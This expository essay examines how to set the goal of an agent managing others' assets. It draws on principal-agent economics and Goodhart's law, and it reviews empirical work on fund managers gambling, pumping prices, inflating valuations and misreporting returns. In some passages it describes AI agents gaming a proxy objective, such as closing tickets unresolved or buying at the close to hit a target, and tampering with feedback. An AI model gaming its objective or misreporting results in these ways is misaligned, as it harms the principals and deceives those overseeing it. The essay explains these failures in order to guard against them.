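# Setting the goal of an agent that manages other people's assets

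## Handing assets to a manager and writing down the goal

People and institutions often have someone else manage their assets. A pension scheme hires an investment firm, and a parent puts money in trust for a child. The principal is the person or group whose wishes or interests the arrangement should serve. The manager is whoever decides what happens to the assets, and may be a person, a firm or a piece of software. The newest kind of manager is an AI agent, an AI system that can buy, sell and pay without anyone approving each step. Economists call every such manager an agent, human or not, and call the difficulties of delegating these decisions the principal-agent problem.

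Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give three reasons for a principal to delegate to a manager: the manager may be more capable, may know more, or may have less valuable things to do with the time. Much of finance consists of such arrangements. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that asset managers trade for clients, brokers route the orders, custodians keep the securities safe and payment firms carry out the transfers. It then extends the same logic to software that pays for things on its own.

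A manager's knowledge is useful only if the client gives him discretion to use it. If the client insists on approving every trade, the manager is left with clerical work. Korinek and Balwit remark that traditional principal-agent theory seldom stresses that discretion makes a manager useful but also lets him do damage when his aims differ from the principal's.

The principal will not be there for most of the decisions, so a mandate has to stand in for her. The mandate is the whole set of instructions, targets, limits and duties under which the manager acts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical work on AI systems that act for people, defines a mandate by its goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and constraints. It treats the mandate as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorization and can revoke. If the goal stays in the principal's head, the manager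 cannot follow it and nobody can hold him to it later.

### A family with $10 million

A family gives a manager $10 million, with the only instruction being to turn it into at least $20 million in ten years. That takes a compound return of about 7.2% a year, and anyone can check the result by looking at the account on the last day. The instruction sets a value target, which is a goal stated as a number for the measured worth of the assets.

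The family wants security for its members. If one of them falls ill or loses a job, or if markets have a bad decade, the money should still be there. Nobody wrote that down, perhaps because it seemed too obvious.

Under the instruction, $20 million is a success and $19 million is a failure, though the family would hardly notice the difference. Ending with $19 million is also no better than ending with nothing, and for a family that wants security, this is the difference that matters. The instruction doesn't cover the years in between, so a manager who reads nothing else cannot tell how far the fund is allowed to fall along the way, or whether somebody will need half a million in cash in year four.

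### Why no mandate covers everything

The family should have written a better instruction, but it could not have written a complete one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align manager and principal perfectly, but economists and legal scholars have accepted for several decades that in practice people can almost never write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

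Some of the reasons they give are limits of the drafters. Nobody can imagine every circumstance that will affect the family's security over ten years, and planning for even the foreseeable ones takes time and lawyers' fees. Other reasons come from the subject matter. A term such as "keep the family secure" may have a definite meaning for the family but be impossible to write in a way that lets an outsider verify whether the manager complied. Some gaps are also deliberate. When both sides expect to learn more later, it can be better to leave a term open and renegotiate it, or let a third party such as a court fill it in, than to fix it now on poor information. A mandate can therefore be incomplete even when it was drafted carefully. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument for language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward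 for every possible pair of input and output.

The family's ability to check on the manager is as limited as its foresight. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the standard gaps in what a principal, here the family, can know. Before hiring the manager, the family cannot fully judge how good he is (economists call this adverse selection). After hiring him, it cannot see whether he is acting faithfully (moral hazard). It may also be unable to prove what it does see to a court or a regulator.

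In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling named the resulting losses agency costs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their analysis to software. The principal pays to monitor the manager, and the manager pays for assurances of good conduct. Some loss still remains because the manager's decisions differ from those the principal would have made. Widening an AI agent's powers lowers the cost of monitoring, since people review less, but raises the remaining loss, since more can go wrong. On this view, no setting brings the total to zero, and the principal can only choose how to trade monitoring costs against the remaining loss.

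### Proxies, gaming and Goodhart's law

A principal who cannot foresee or watch everything relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what she cares about. The family's $20 million is a reasonable proxy for security, since a family with more money is safer, other things being equal.

Gaming a proxy means improving it in ways that do not help, or that harm, what it stands for. In an example Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from the contract literature, a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics mislead customers about the repairs their cars need. Completed repairs are easier to count than honest diagnoses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them without resolving them.

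The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people start steering by it. Charles Goodhart, then a monetary economist at the Bank of England, made the observation at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia's proceedings list his contribution as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Central banks had noticed that the quantity of money moved with national income, and had begun to set targets for it. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, a think-tank article that draws on an interview with Goodhart, whichever measure of money a country chose as its target soon lost its relation to the size of the economy, because bankers changed their behaviour to meet the target. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the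 anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart himself calls his law "a throwaway line in a speech", and it deserves little deference. It generalizes from a few years of monetary statistics. It doesn't predict how badly or how soon a particular measure will go wrong, and later writers have had to split it into variants to explain how measures fail. But the basic idea applies to the family's account. The balance is decent evidence of how safe the family is while nobody is trying to raise it, but once the manager tries to, it can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety.

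### Five ways to set the goal

The family could have instructed its manager in at least five ways.

- With a value target, the family names a figure for the worth of the fund and a date, as it has done here.
- With preservation as the goal, the manager must above all not lose what the family already has, whether that means the sum itself, what the sum will buy or the choices it leaves open.
- With stated intent, the family writes down what the money is for, and the manager works out what follows from that.
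- With limits on powers, the family rules out certain acts whatever the goal, such as borrowing or putting more than a tenth of the fund into one company.
- With duties judged afterwards, the manager owes the family loyalty and prudence, and a court or another outsider decides later whether he showed them.

A family can combine them. They differ in how much the principal must foresee and in who decides what to do in cases she did not foresee.

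### Conflicting interests and badly stated goals

A mandate can fail because the manager and the principal want different things, or because the principal has asked for the wrong thing. Most of the economics research on delegation is about conflicting interests, while much of the worry about AI agents is about badly stated goals.

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, put the contrast in symbols, starting from a model that the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1979. Let *Y* be the outcome that both sides can observe, here the final worth of the fund. Let *s(Y)* be the manager's pay, which depends on that outcome, and let *e* be the effort he puts in, which the family cannot see. A human manager chooses the *e* that maximizes

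E[ *u*( *s(Y)* ) | *e* ] − *c(e)*

where E stands for the expected value, *u* for how much he values his pay and *c(e)* for what the effort costs him. The family's interests appear nowhere in that expression. The family can reach him only through *s*, by arranging the pay so that what suits him also suits them. An AI agent, in the model of Kurz and colleagues, chooses instead the action *a* that maximizes

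*F*( *a* | *I* )

where *F* is the objective that somebody has written for it and *I* is the information it has received. Pay has dropped out, and so have the manager's tastes and his dislike of effort. The principal now has to get *F* and *I* right.

Suppose the family instructs an AI agent to maximize the chance of having $20 million in ten years. The agent gains nothing at the family's expense and hides nothing. Even without making a mistake, it can choose a portfolio that raises both the chance of reaching $20 million and the chance of ending with very little. Korinek and Balwit divide the path from wish to action into three steps: the principal identifies what she wants, conveys it to the agent, and relies on the agent to turn it into actions. Here the agent carries out the third step correctly, but the second step fails because the family conveyed a number instead of what it wanted.

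Greater intelligence in the manager does not solve this problem by itself, as Kurz and colleagues prove in a small proposition. Suppose two families hand over the same sum with the same words, but one wants security, the other hopes to buy a business in year ten, and no portfolio is best for both. A manager with only those words receives identical input in the two cases. Any rule that chooses from that input alone can guarantee the best portfolio to at most one family, however much computing power it uses. The manager needs more information, which it could get by asking, for instance.

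The same researchers simulated this mechanism with four invented wealthy clients, including a retiree drawing down savings and a client with debts in a foreign currency, and derived eight decisions from the clients' mandates. They then dropped or altered one piece of information at a time and optimized faithfully on the resulting information. Leaving out what the client owed produced two choices that broke the client's liquidity requirements. Misstating how much weight to give the client's interests relative to the wealth manager's changed four choices that were otherwise permissible. The simulation shows how harm can arise without disloyalty, because the optimizer was faithful by design, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the cases were invented. The work also appeared in the journal of the institute that employs its first author.

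The model assumes that an AI agent has no interests of its own, an assumption that needs some care. An actual AI agent's goals come from its training and instructions, and either may differ from what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that designer and machine share a goal in principle, but they point out that the machine acts on its stated reward. Where that reward differs from what people value, each side takes actions that score well on its own measure even if they score badly on the other's, and the situation becomes strategic although nobody intended it. Korinek and Balwit soften the contrast between human and AI agents by noting that parents and military leaders don't only reward people for behaving well, but also try to change what those people want. Perhaps human and AI managers differ only in how much of their motivation the principal can influence.

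Human managers can also infer what a contract leaves unsaid, an advantage the symbols don't capture. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid only for moving boxes across a room and finds a vase in the way. She walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that breaking one could lose her money or reputation, or at least embarrass her, so she reads the contract as if it told her not to. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. They were writing in 2018 about systems that learn from a reward alone. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about what people mind, so it has more to fill the gaps with, but it may not use that knowledge when the instruction mentions only a balance.

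A manager who shares the family's aims can still harm the family by lacking information. For example, a loyal manager who does not know that a daughter will soon need expensive treatment may lock the money away. LaCroix makes this point about human managers, for whom he says conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause problems. He argues that with an AI agent, a misspecified objective is enough to cause problems on its own.

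The two kinds of failure often occur together, because a family's money may pass through a firm that uses AI. The firm then both manages the family's money and writes the AI agent's objective. Kurz and colleagues think the firm's commercial interests will enter that objective whether or not anyone states them, so they propose including them openly, with a stated weight, and making legal duties and the client's mandate hard constraints. With the weights they chose, the agent picked a more elaborate service than the one best for the client in six of eight simulated decisions. In each of those six cases, the client gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and the firm gained between €3,062 and €10,381. These choices reflected the firm's preferences, as written into the agent's instructions, rather than any interests of the agent's own.

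## Ways to reach a value target without serving the principal

The manager buys or sells something, the holdings gain or lose value, somebody appraises them, and the manager reports the total. The family sees only that total, whether the manager is self-interested or merely takes the target literally. It may reach $20 million because the holdings have become worth more, as the family hopes, or because the manager gambled, pushed up a price, chose a generous valuation or reported a false number. Investment funds have long records of returns, which economists have searched for signs of several of these methods.

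### Gambling when behind

Suppose the fund holds $14 million with two years to go. An ordinary portfolio would have to earn about 19.5% a year to reach $20 million, which is unlikely. But if the manager could stake the whole fund on a single fair bet, he would have a 70% chance of ending with exactly $20 million and a 30% chance of ending with nothing. The average outcome is still $14 million, so the bet creates no wealth. Yet under the family's instruction, it is far better than safe bonds, which would almost certainly miss the target. Selling options is a less obvious way to gamble, since it can bring in steady income for years before a large loss.

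Few professional managers have a target like this one, but many compete for rank, which can have a similar effect. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested whether fund managers who are behind at mid-year take more risk for the rest of the year. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, by Brown and Starks in strategy+business, explains the incentive. New money goes mostly to the funds with the best recent returns, while poorly performing funds keep most of their existing money. A typical bonus might be 100% of base salary for a manager in the top quarter of comparable funds, 50% for one in the next quarter and nothing for anyone below the median. A manager who is well below the median in July therefore has little to lose by taking more risk.

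The 1996 study covered 334 growth-oriented mutual funds between 1976 and 1991 and treated each year as a separate tournament. It divided the funds into mid-year winners and losers, then compared each fund's volatility (how widely its returns swing) before and after mid-year. Losers increased their volatility more than winners did. The article in strategy+business, which covers 1980 to 1991, adds that the tendency grew stronger towards the end.

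Other researchers have disagreed about whether this happens. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the effect disappeared when he used daily returns, which give much better estimates of volatility than monthly ones. He traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates caused by correlation between one day's return and the next. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a different flaw. Sorting funds by their returns in the first half of the year also sorts them by how much risk they took, and unusual levels of risk tend to return to normal. The data can therefore look like a tournament even if no manager has reacted to his rank. After correcting for this, Schwarz again found that laggards increased their risk.

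Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, model several managers competing for one prize. All of them take as much risk as possible from the start, so trailing managers cannot add more late in the year, while a leader who is far enough ahead does best by cutting risk to protect the lead. Their daily data for 1999 to 2022 partly support the model. Funds that led at the end of June then reduced their annualized volatility by 0.421% relative to funds in the middle, and those with the largest leads cut the most. But trailing funds also cut theirs, by 0.337%, which the model does not predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers of trailing funds may fear losing their jobs.

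The 1996 result is weaker evidence of gambling than it first appears, because comparing losers with winners can't show whether the losers added risk or the winners reduced it. The incentive to gamble is clear, though, and an AI agent lacks one restraint that may hold back a human manager, the fear of losing his job.

### Buying at the close

American equity mutual funds generally value the stocks they hold at the day's closing price. A manager can raise the closing price of a stock the fund already holds by buying more of it minutes before the market closes, which also raises the recorded value of the whole holding. This is known as portfolio pumping or painting the tape, and US regulators regard it as illegal.

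Suppose that on the last day of year ten the family's fund stands at $19.8 million, including $4 million of seldom-traded shares in a small company. If a few late purchases push the share price up by 5%, the fund closes at $20 million and the manager meets the target, even though the price may fall back the next morning.

*Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) examined the daily returns of 2,829 equity funds from January 1985 to August 1997, along with fund indices that ran to July 2000. On the last trading day of the year, 80% of the funds beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but only 37% did on the next trading day. At the ends of the other quarters the figures were 62% and 40%, while ordinary month-ends showed little of this pattern. The inflation in fund values was about 0.5% a year for funds that held large companies and well over 2% for those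 that held small ones, whose share prices are easier to move.

Carhart and colleagues found the strongest effect among the best-performing funds. On the last day of the year, the top 5% of funds beat the S&P 500 by an average of 1.11%, against 0.62% for the others, and the top funds also fell back more the next day. This fits the way investors behave, since a higher rank attracts the most new money when a fund is already near the top. There was no sign that funds just short of the index pumped to beat it. That would have left a surplus of annual returns at or just above the index's, but of the 15,541 returns studied, 86 were 0.1% below it, 81 matched it and 74 were 0.1% above.

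Trading records from 1993 to 1999 fit the same explanation. The smallest fifth of stocks rose by more than 1% in the last half-hour of the year, when the number of trades was 17% above normal. A separate test on fund portfolios from 1989 to 1995 found that year-end prices were more inflated for stocks held by the top funds than for comparable stocks. Carhart and colleagues could not see who had placed the orders, so their evidence is circumstantial. However, they note that one Canadian firm, RT Capital Management, admitted the practice and paid C$3.08 million to settle.

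Later studies support the pattern more than the explanation for it. Kim (2020), in *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, cites work by Patel and Sarkissian in which the worst performers, not the best, inflated their returns most between 1992 and 2015. Kim also cites a 2014 study by Hu and others, who used institutional investors' trading records and attributed the year-end rise to a lack of selling rather than aggressive buying. If they are right, prices can jump at year-end without anyone pushing them up. But Gallagher, Gardner and Swan, in *Portfolio pumping*, observed managers' daily trades and found that on the last day of the quarter, active managers tended to buy illiquid stocks in which they already had unusually large positions.

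In *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds*, Duong and Meschke report that pumping increased markedly between 1997 and 2001 and then fell sharply. They think the most likely cause of the fall is attention from academics and the press, which led to pressure from investors and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

Kim found that some pumping had moved to less conspicuous dates. The research firm Morningstar rates funds every month and gives five stars to the top 10%, so a tiny improvement near a cut-off can bring in a lot of money. On the last day of the month, funds close to a cut-off earned between 0.56 and 1.35 hundredths of a percent more than funds farther away. The effect vanished when Kim ranked the funds by the wrong version of Morningstar's method, using the new one for the years before a 2002 revision and the old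 one for the years after it, which makes coincidence less likely. Before the revision, the effect was strongest at the ends of quarters. Afterward, it appeared mainly at ordinary month-ends, when regulators had less reason to look. Because the amounts are minute, the effect matters more as evidence of how managers adapt than as a cost to investors.

### Valuing assets that rarely trade

A closing price at least comes from a trade, but a building or a stake in a private fund may not trade for years, so someone has to estimate its value. The estimate often comes from the manager or another firm that also benefits from a high figure.

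A manager can show a gain by buying a stake in a private fund for less than the value the fund reports. If a holder who wants cash sells a stake reported at 100 to the family's manager for 80, US accounting rules generally let the manager carry it at 100 and show a 25% gain on day one. The companies in the fund have not changed, and nobody has lied about the price or the reported value.

Whether the gain is real depends on why the seller accepted 80 for a stake the fund valued at 100. If the seller needed money quickly, the buyer may have got a bargain. If the fund's estimate was out of date or too high, 80 was probably closer to the stake's real value and there is no gain. The manager's account shows the same gain in both cases until the fund sells its companies or someone makes an offer for the stake. A manager who had to resell the stake the next day would have little reason to expect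 100.

A manager with $16 million in the last week of year ten could spend all of it on such stakes and report $20 million. He would meet the target after earning only about 4.8% a year instead of 7.2%. He would also put the family's entire fortune into assets it could not sell quickly without a loss, and ready cash is a large part of what the family means by security.

Each stake produces this gain only once, so a fund that relies on it for steady returns has to keep buying. If the fund is open to new investors at its reported value, they pay 100 for something the fund has just bought for 80, while anyone who leaves at that value receives more than the market would have paid. Carhart and colleagues describe the same transfer in mutual funds whose prices have been pumped up. Investors as a group neither gain nor lose, but those who buy at the inflated price lose money to those who sell.

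Estimated values also allow a manager to smooth returns, which means spreading a gain or loss over several periods. Let *r*ₜ be the true return in quarter *t*, and suppose the manager reports

*R*ₜ = θ*r*ₜ + (1 − θ)*r*ₜ₋₁

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The average reported return is the same as the true average in the long run. But if true returns are independent from one quarter to the next, the variance of the reported returns is only θ² + (1 − θ)² times the true variance. With θ at one half, reported volatility is about 71% of true volatility. A quarter in which the fund loses 20%, followed by a flat one, appears as two quarters that each lose 10%. Smoothing does not help the manager reach $20 million, but it makes the journey look safer than it was, and the family might have wanted to stop him along the way.

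Smooth returns can come from bad faith or from an honest appraiser who relies on last quarter's sales of similar buildings. We can't tell which from the returns alone.

Showing that managers inflate their estimates is also harder than showing that they could. Chan (2021), in *Discontinuities in Returns*, used confidential filings that Australian pension funds must make to their regulator, covering 12,412 fund-quarters from 2013 to 2018. Chan removed every unrealized gain and loss on unlisted equities, such as shares in private companies, because these depend on managers' own valuations. The distribution of returns kept essentially the same smooth shape. This is good evidence that the managers were not reporting small losses as gains. It is weaker evidence against a manager overstating everything by a similar amount, since that would move the whole distribution without changing its shape.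 The funds also held only 10% to 20% of their portfolios outside bonds and equities, so a fund made up mostly of private assets could behave quite differently.

### Reporting small losses as small gains

Chan was responding to a well-known claim about hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that serve mainly institutions and wealthy people. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool (2009) pooled monthly returns from many of these funds. If returns follow a smooth distribution, about as many should fall just below zero as just above it. Bollen and Pool found far more small gains than small losses, in funds of all ages and in both live and defunct funds.

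Two further findings pointed to misreporting. The gap was absent in the three months before an audit. It also disappeared when Bollen and Pool measured returns over two months at a time, which suggests that small gains tended to reverse soon afterwards. They conclude that temporarily overstated returns cause at least part of the gap. Chan reports that Bollen and Pool estimated that there were over 20,000 cases in a single database between 1994 and 2005.

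A manager who reports small losses as small gains gets a record with few losing months, which may keep a nervous family from asking questions or moving its money. Reporting a 0.1% loss as a 0.1% gain overstates a $10 million account by only $20,000, so he will not double the fund this way.

In *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, Jorion and Schwarz offer an innocent explanation for why hedge funds report more small gains than small losses. Hedge funds usually charge a fee on gains but not on losses, and the databases record returns after fees. A 20% fee turns gross gains between 0 and 1% into net gains between 0 and 0.8%, and leaves losses unchanged. The same number of gains then falls in a narrower range, so net returns are 25% denser just above zero than just below it. In funds that buy some shares and bet against others, which hold few illiquid assets, this difference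 disappeared when returns were measured before fees. It shrank but did not disappear in funds with less liquid holdings. Jorion and Schwarz attribute the remainder largely to the assets themselves, partly because bond yields rarely go below zero.

Chan attributes the gap to dividends. In the Australian data, the gap appears in total returns but not in capital returns, which exclude dividends, interest and rent. Income lifted the total returns of many funds with small capital losses to just above zero. Chan found the same gap in the returns of shares listed on American exchanges between 1994 and 2005, whose prices no fund manager reports.

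Given these two challenges, a shortage of small losses is poor evidence of misreporting on its own. It would also be a wasteful way to choose whom to investigate, because the SEC examined only 321 hedge fund managers in all of 2006, as Chan points out. Chan's account may also explain the two-month result, since income matters less relative to price changes over longer periods. The audit result is the part of Bollen and Pool's case that has held up best, because fees and dividends don't so easily explain why the gap closes shortly before an audit, when funds still collect both.

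### Inflation, debt and costs outside the account

Even if every price and report is honest, $20 million may not mean what the family assumed, and the account may leave out something that matters.

The instruction sets the target in dollars without adjusting for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $20 million in ten years will buy what about $14.9 million buys today. At 7.2%, it will buy what $10 million buys today, so a manager whose assets merely keep up with prices meets the target and leaves the family no richer. Inflation in the United States was higher than that on average between 1972 and 1982, when consumer prices more than doubled.

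The manager can reach the target faster by borrowing. If it borrows $10 million in the fund's name and deposits it in the account, the balance doubles to $20 million on the first day. The family won't see the loan if it checks only the account, as its instruction suggests. Setting the target for assets minus debts would prevent this, but the manager would still have a reason to borrow. Suppose the $20 million earns 7% and the loan costs 5%. The fund gains $900,000 after interest, or 9% of the family's own money, and the extra 2 percentage points look like skill. If the assets instead fall by 30%, the family loses $6 million, or 60% of what it had.

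Deposits cause a similar confusion. If a grandmother leaves the family $2 million and her executor pays it into the fund, the balance rises by $2 million even though the manager has earned nothing. A manager who is behind schedule has a reason to encourage such deposits.

He can also increase the fund's value in ways that harm other people. Suppose the fund owns a block of flats, and the manager saves $100,000 a year by no longer repairing the heating. If appraisers value the building at 20 times its annual income, the saving adds $2 million to the account. The tenants live in cold flats, and the building will eventually deteriorate too, though perhaps not before year ten. AI agents that run businesses can likewise raise a balance by mistreating customers or rivals. The fund's value also leaves out some costs to the family itself, such as the tax it will owe when the fund sells assets that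 have risen in value.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. These help separate cases that need different remedies, although several of the family's problems do not fit them well.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing whatever scores highest on the proxy also selects for errors in its favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The same problem arises with the private fund stakes. If the manager searches for the largest gaps between price and reported value, he will tend to find the funds that overstate their value the most, even if he believes he is looking for bargains.

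*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out how much harm this does in a simple model,

*M* = *G* + ξ

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose *G* and ξ are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A stake that looks 20 points better than average is then, on average, 10 points better. Choosing by the measure is disappointing but still worthwhile, and a careful buyer can allow for the expected error in advance. The result changes if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes. Among the highest values of *M*, a higher measure then goes with a lower *G*. For the family, the danger depends less on the typical valuation error than on whether a few funds are wildly wrong.

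In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal over the usual range but not outside it. Among ordinary diversified portfolios, one with a better chance of reaching $20 million will often also leave the family more secure. The all-or-nothing bet at $14 million is outside that range. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the behaviour changes sharply as the search for a high score becomes more thorough.

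Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answers from a language model. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't necessarily make them more informative. Similarly, a share price usually rises because buyers have learned something good about the company, but a manager who buys at the close raises it without any such news. The grandmother's bequest is another example if the family is using the balance to judge the manager's skill.

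*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines adversarial Goodhart as involving adversaries who try to game the chosen proxy. Managers who inflate prices near Morningstar's cut-offs, and switch to other dates when regulators start watching, are a clear example.

These managers also fit the causal variant. The first three variants describe how a measure diverges from a goal, while the adversarial one describes someone trying to cause that divergence, so a single act can fit both the adversarial variant and one of the others. It is also unclear whether the adversary must have interests of his own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* requires only that the trained system actively manipulates the proxy. On that definition, an AI agent that buys at the close to meet the family's target would count even if it gained nothing.

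False reports fit less well, because the manager leaves the fund's real value alone and changes only what the family hears. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses "gaming" for exploiting loopholes in the stated objective, and treats tampering with feedback as a separate problem that can arise even when the objective is correct. Defining the balance more carefully would stop the manager from counting a loan as wealth, but not from inventing a number.

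Inflation fits the scheme poorly for a different reason. It can make the target fail even when nobody is trying to exploit it. If the family cares only about its own wealth, the case of the cold tenants doesn't fit the scheme at all, because the measure and the goal rise together and the tenants bear the harm.

The late gamble only partly fits the extremal variant. Every outcome of the bet appears correctly in the account, and $20 million really would make the family safer. The problem is the all-or-nothing target or bonus, so measuring the fund more accurately would not remove the temptation to gamble.

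## What better fees and performance measures can prevent

The family could try to reward skill instead of setting an all-or-nothing target. It could pay the manager a share of his excess return, meaning his return above that of a benchmark the family could have held without him. Or it could judge him by a score that accounts for risk. Both approaches are vulnerable to a kind of gamble that can look like skill for years.

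In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) illustrates the gamble with an imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners, which starts with $10 million, as the family does. Lo calculated what one simple strategy would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund would have returned an average of 3.7% a month, compared with 1.4% for the S&P 500, and lost money in only six of the 96 months, compared with 36 for the index. The $10 million would have grown to about $282 million, a total return of 2,721%.

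The strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500. A put option pays its holder if the index falls below a set level (the strike price), so the seller is insuring the buyer against a fall. The fund sold puts with strikes about 7% below the current index and kept the premiums when the index stayed above the strike. This takes no insight into companies or markets, only a willingness to bear tail risk (a small chance of a very large loss).

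Lo describes the first trade in enough detail to calculate how large the loss could have been. In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold puts on 230,000 units of the index at a strike of 360 and collected about $1.1 million. If the index had fallen 20% by the time the options expired in March, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than it had. No such fall happened in those eight years. The index's worst month was August 1998, when it fell 8.9% and the fund lost 18.3%, but the fund still finished the year up 87%.

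### How an unskilled manager can copy a skilled one

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. Take government bonds as the benchmark, and let *x*ₜ be the factor by which a manager multiplies what the bonds would have delivered in year *t*. An *x*ₜ of 1.1 is then an excess return of 10%. An unskilled manager is one who has no strategy with an expected *x*ₜ above 1. He can nevertheless reproduce any series of factors *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_T that a skilled manager achieves, provided none is below 1, with a probability of at least

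1 / ( *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*_T )

He doesn't need to know how the skilled manager invests. He only needs a market in options.

The proof covers one year at a time. Suppose the mimic, as Foster and Young call him, wants to add 10% to a fund of $10 million. He chooses an option that pays $1 if the index is below a certain level on a certain date, with the level set so that the option costs 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1 cents. He sells 11 million of these options for $1 million, so the fund now holds $11 million. If the index isn't below that level on the date, he owes nothing and the fund is 10% ahead. If it is, he owes the buyers all $11 million.

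The fund's chance of ruin in the year is at most 9.1%, so its chance of survival is at least 1/1.1. This is because investors expect shares to earn more than bonds, which makes the price of insurance against a fall at least as high as the true odds justify. The mimic can complete the trade in a day, hold bonds for the rest of the year and repeat the trade the next year, so the yearly chances of survival multiply.

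The all-or-nothing bet that had a 70% chance of turning the family's $14 million into $20 million follows the same rule, since 14/20 is 70%. If bonds pay 5% a year, the family's original $10 million grows to $16.3 million in ten years without any manager. Reaching $20 million then requires multiplying the fund by only 1.23, so before fees an unskilled manager can have an 81% chance of meeting the family's target and a 19% chance of leaving them with nothing.

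A more ambitious mimic might aim for an excess return of 10% every year for ten years. His chance of success is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%.

He would also be well paid. Hedge funds commonly charge "two and twenty", a yearly fee of 2% of the assets plus 20% of the excess return. With bonds at 5% and an excess return of 10%, each dollar grows to 1.10 × 1.05 = $1.155. The management fee is 2% of that, or 2.31 cents. The bonus is 20% of the 10.5 cents above what the bonds paid, or 2.10 cents. The total is 4.41 cents for each dollar at the start of the year, which is 3.8% of the value at the end. (Foster and Young's own calculation mistakes the 2.3% for the bonus and the 4.4% for a share of the year-end value.)

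On $10 million over ten years, a skilled manager who really delivers these returns collects about $7.4 million in fees and leaves the family with $28.6 million. A mimic can expect to collect about $4.2 million, allowing for the chance of a crash each year. He leaves the family with about $11.0 million on average, compared with $16.3 million if it had bought the bonds itself. By the second part of the theorem, the mimic earns at least as much as the skilled manager in proportion to the returns each can be expected to deliver.

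The theorem assumes that options trade at fair prices and without costs, and that the manager cares only about average earnings, not risk. Foster and Young reply that a cautious mimic could open several funds under different names and run an independent gamble in each. The theorem shows that mimicry is possible and pays well, but it doesn't show how many managers do it.

The family bears the same risk whether the mimic is dishonest or sincerely believes that a crash is less likely than option prices imply. A Project Syndicate commentary adds that fraud is hard to prove because a manager can always claim he thought the odds were better.

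### High-water marks, deferred bonuses and penalties

Many hedge funds already pay the bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak, or high-water mark. This stops a manager from collecting twice for the same gain when the fund falls and then recovers. But the mimic's fund, which holds bonds and collects premiums, reaches a new peak every year until the year it is wiped out, so the rule never reduces his bonus.

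High-water marks protect investors less than they seem to, even when no manager is mimicking another. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2021) found that over 22 years the effective rate of incentive fees across hedge funds was about 50%, although the average contract set it at about 20%. Part of the reason is that investors pay fees on one fund's gains but get nothing back for another's losses. At a 20% rate, an investor with one fund that gains $1 million and another that loses $1 million pays $200,000 on a combined profit of zero. A high-water mark requires the losing fund to earn back its loss before charging again, but the fund may close instead. Investors make this worse by moving their money to funds that have recently done well.

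Postponing the bonus for ten years barely reduces what a mimic can expect to earn. Most mimics who aim for 10% a year will have crashed by then, but the postponed bonus is a share of a decade of compounded gains, and its size makes up for much of the lower chance of collecting it. On the family's $10 million, the bonus would be about $4.3 million if the fund survived, so its expected value is about $1.7 million. The mimic can also expect about $2.4 million in management fees over the decade, which brings his expected total to $4.1 million, compared with $4.2 million with yearly bonuses. Foster and Young give the equivalent of the $4.3 million as the expected bonus, but he receives that much only if there is no crash.

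A clawback requires the manager to repay earlier bonuses after a loss. If he has to repay all of them, he is in much the same position as a manager whose bonus is postponed, because he keeps the money only if the fund survives.

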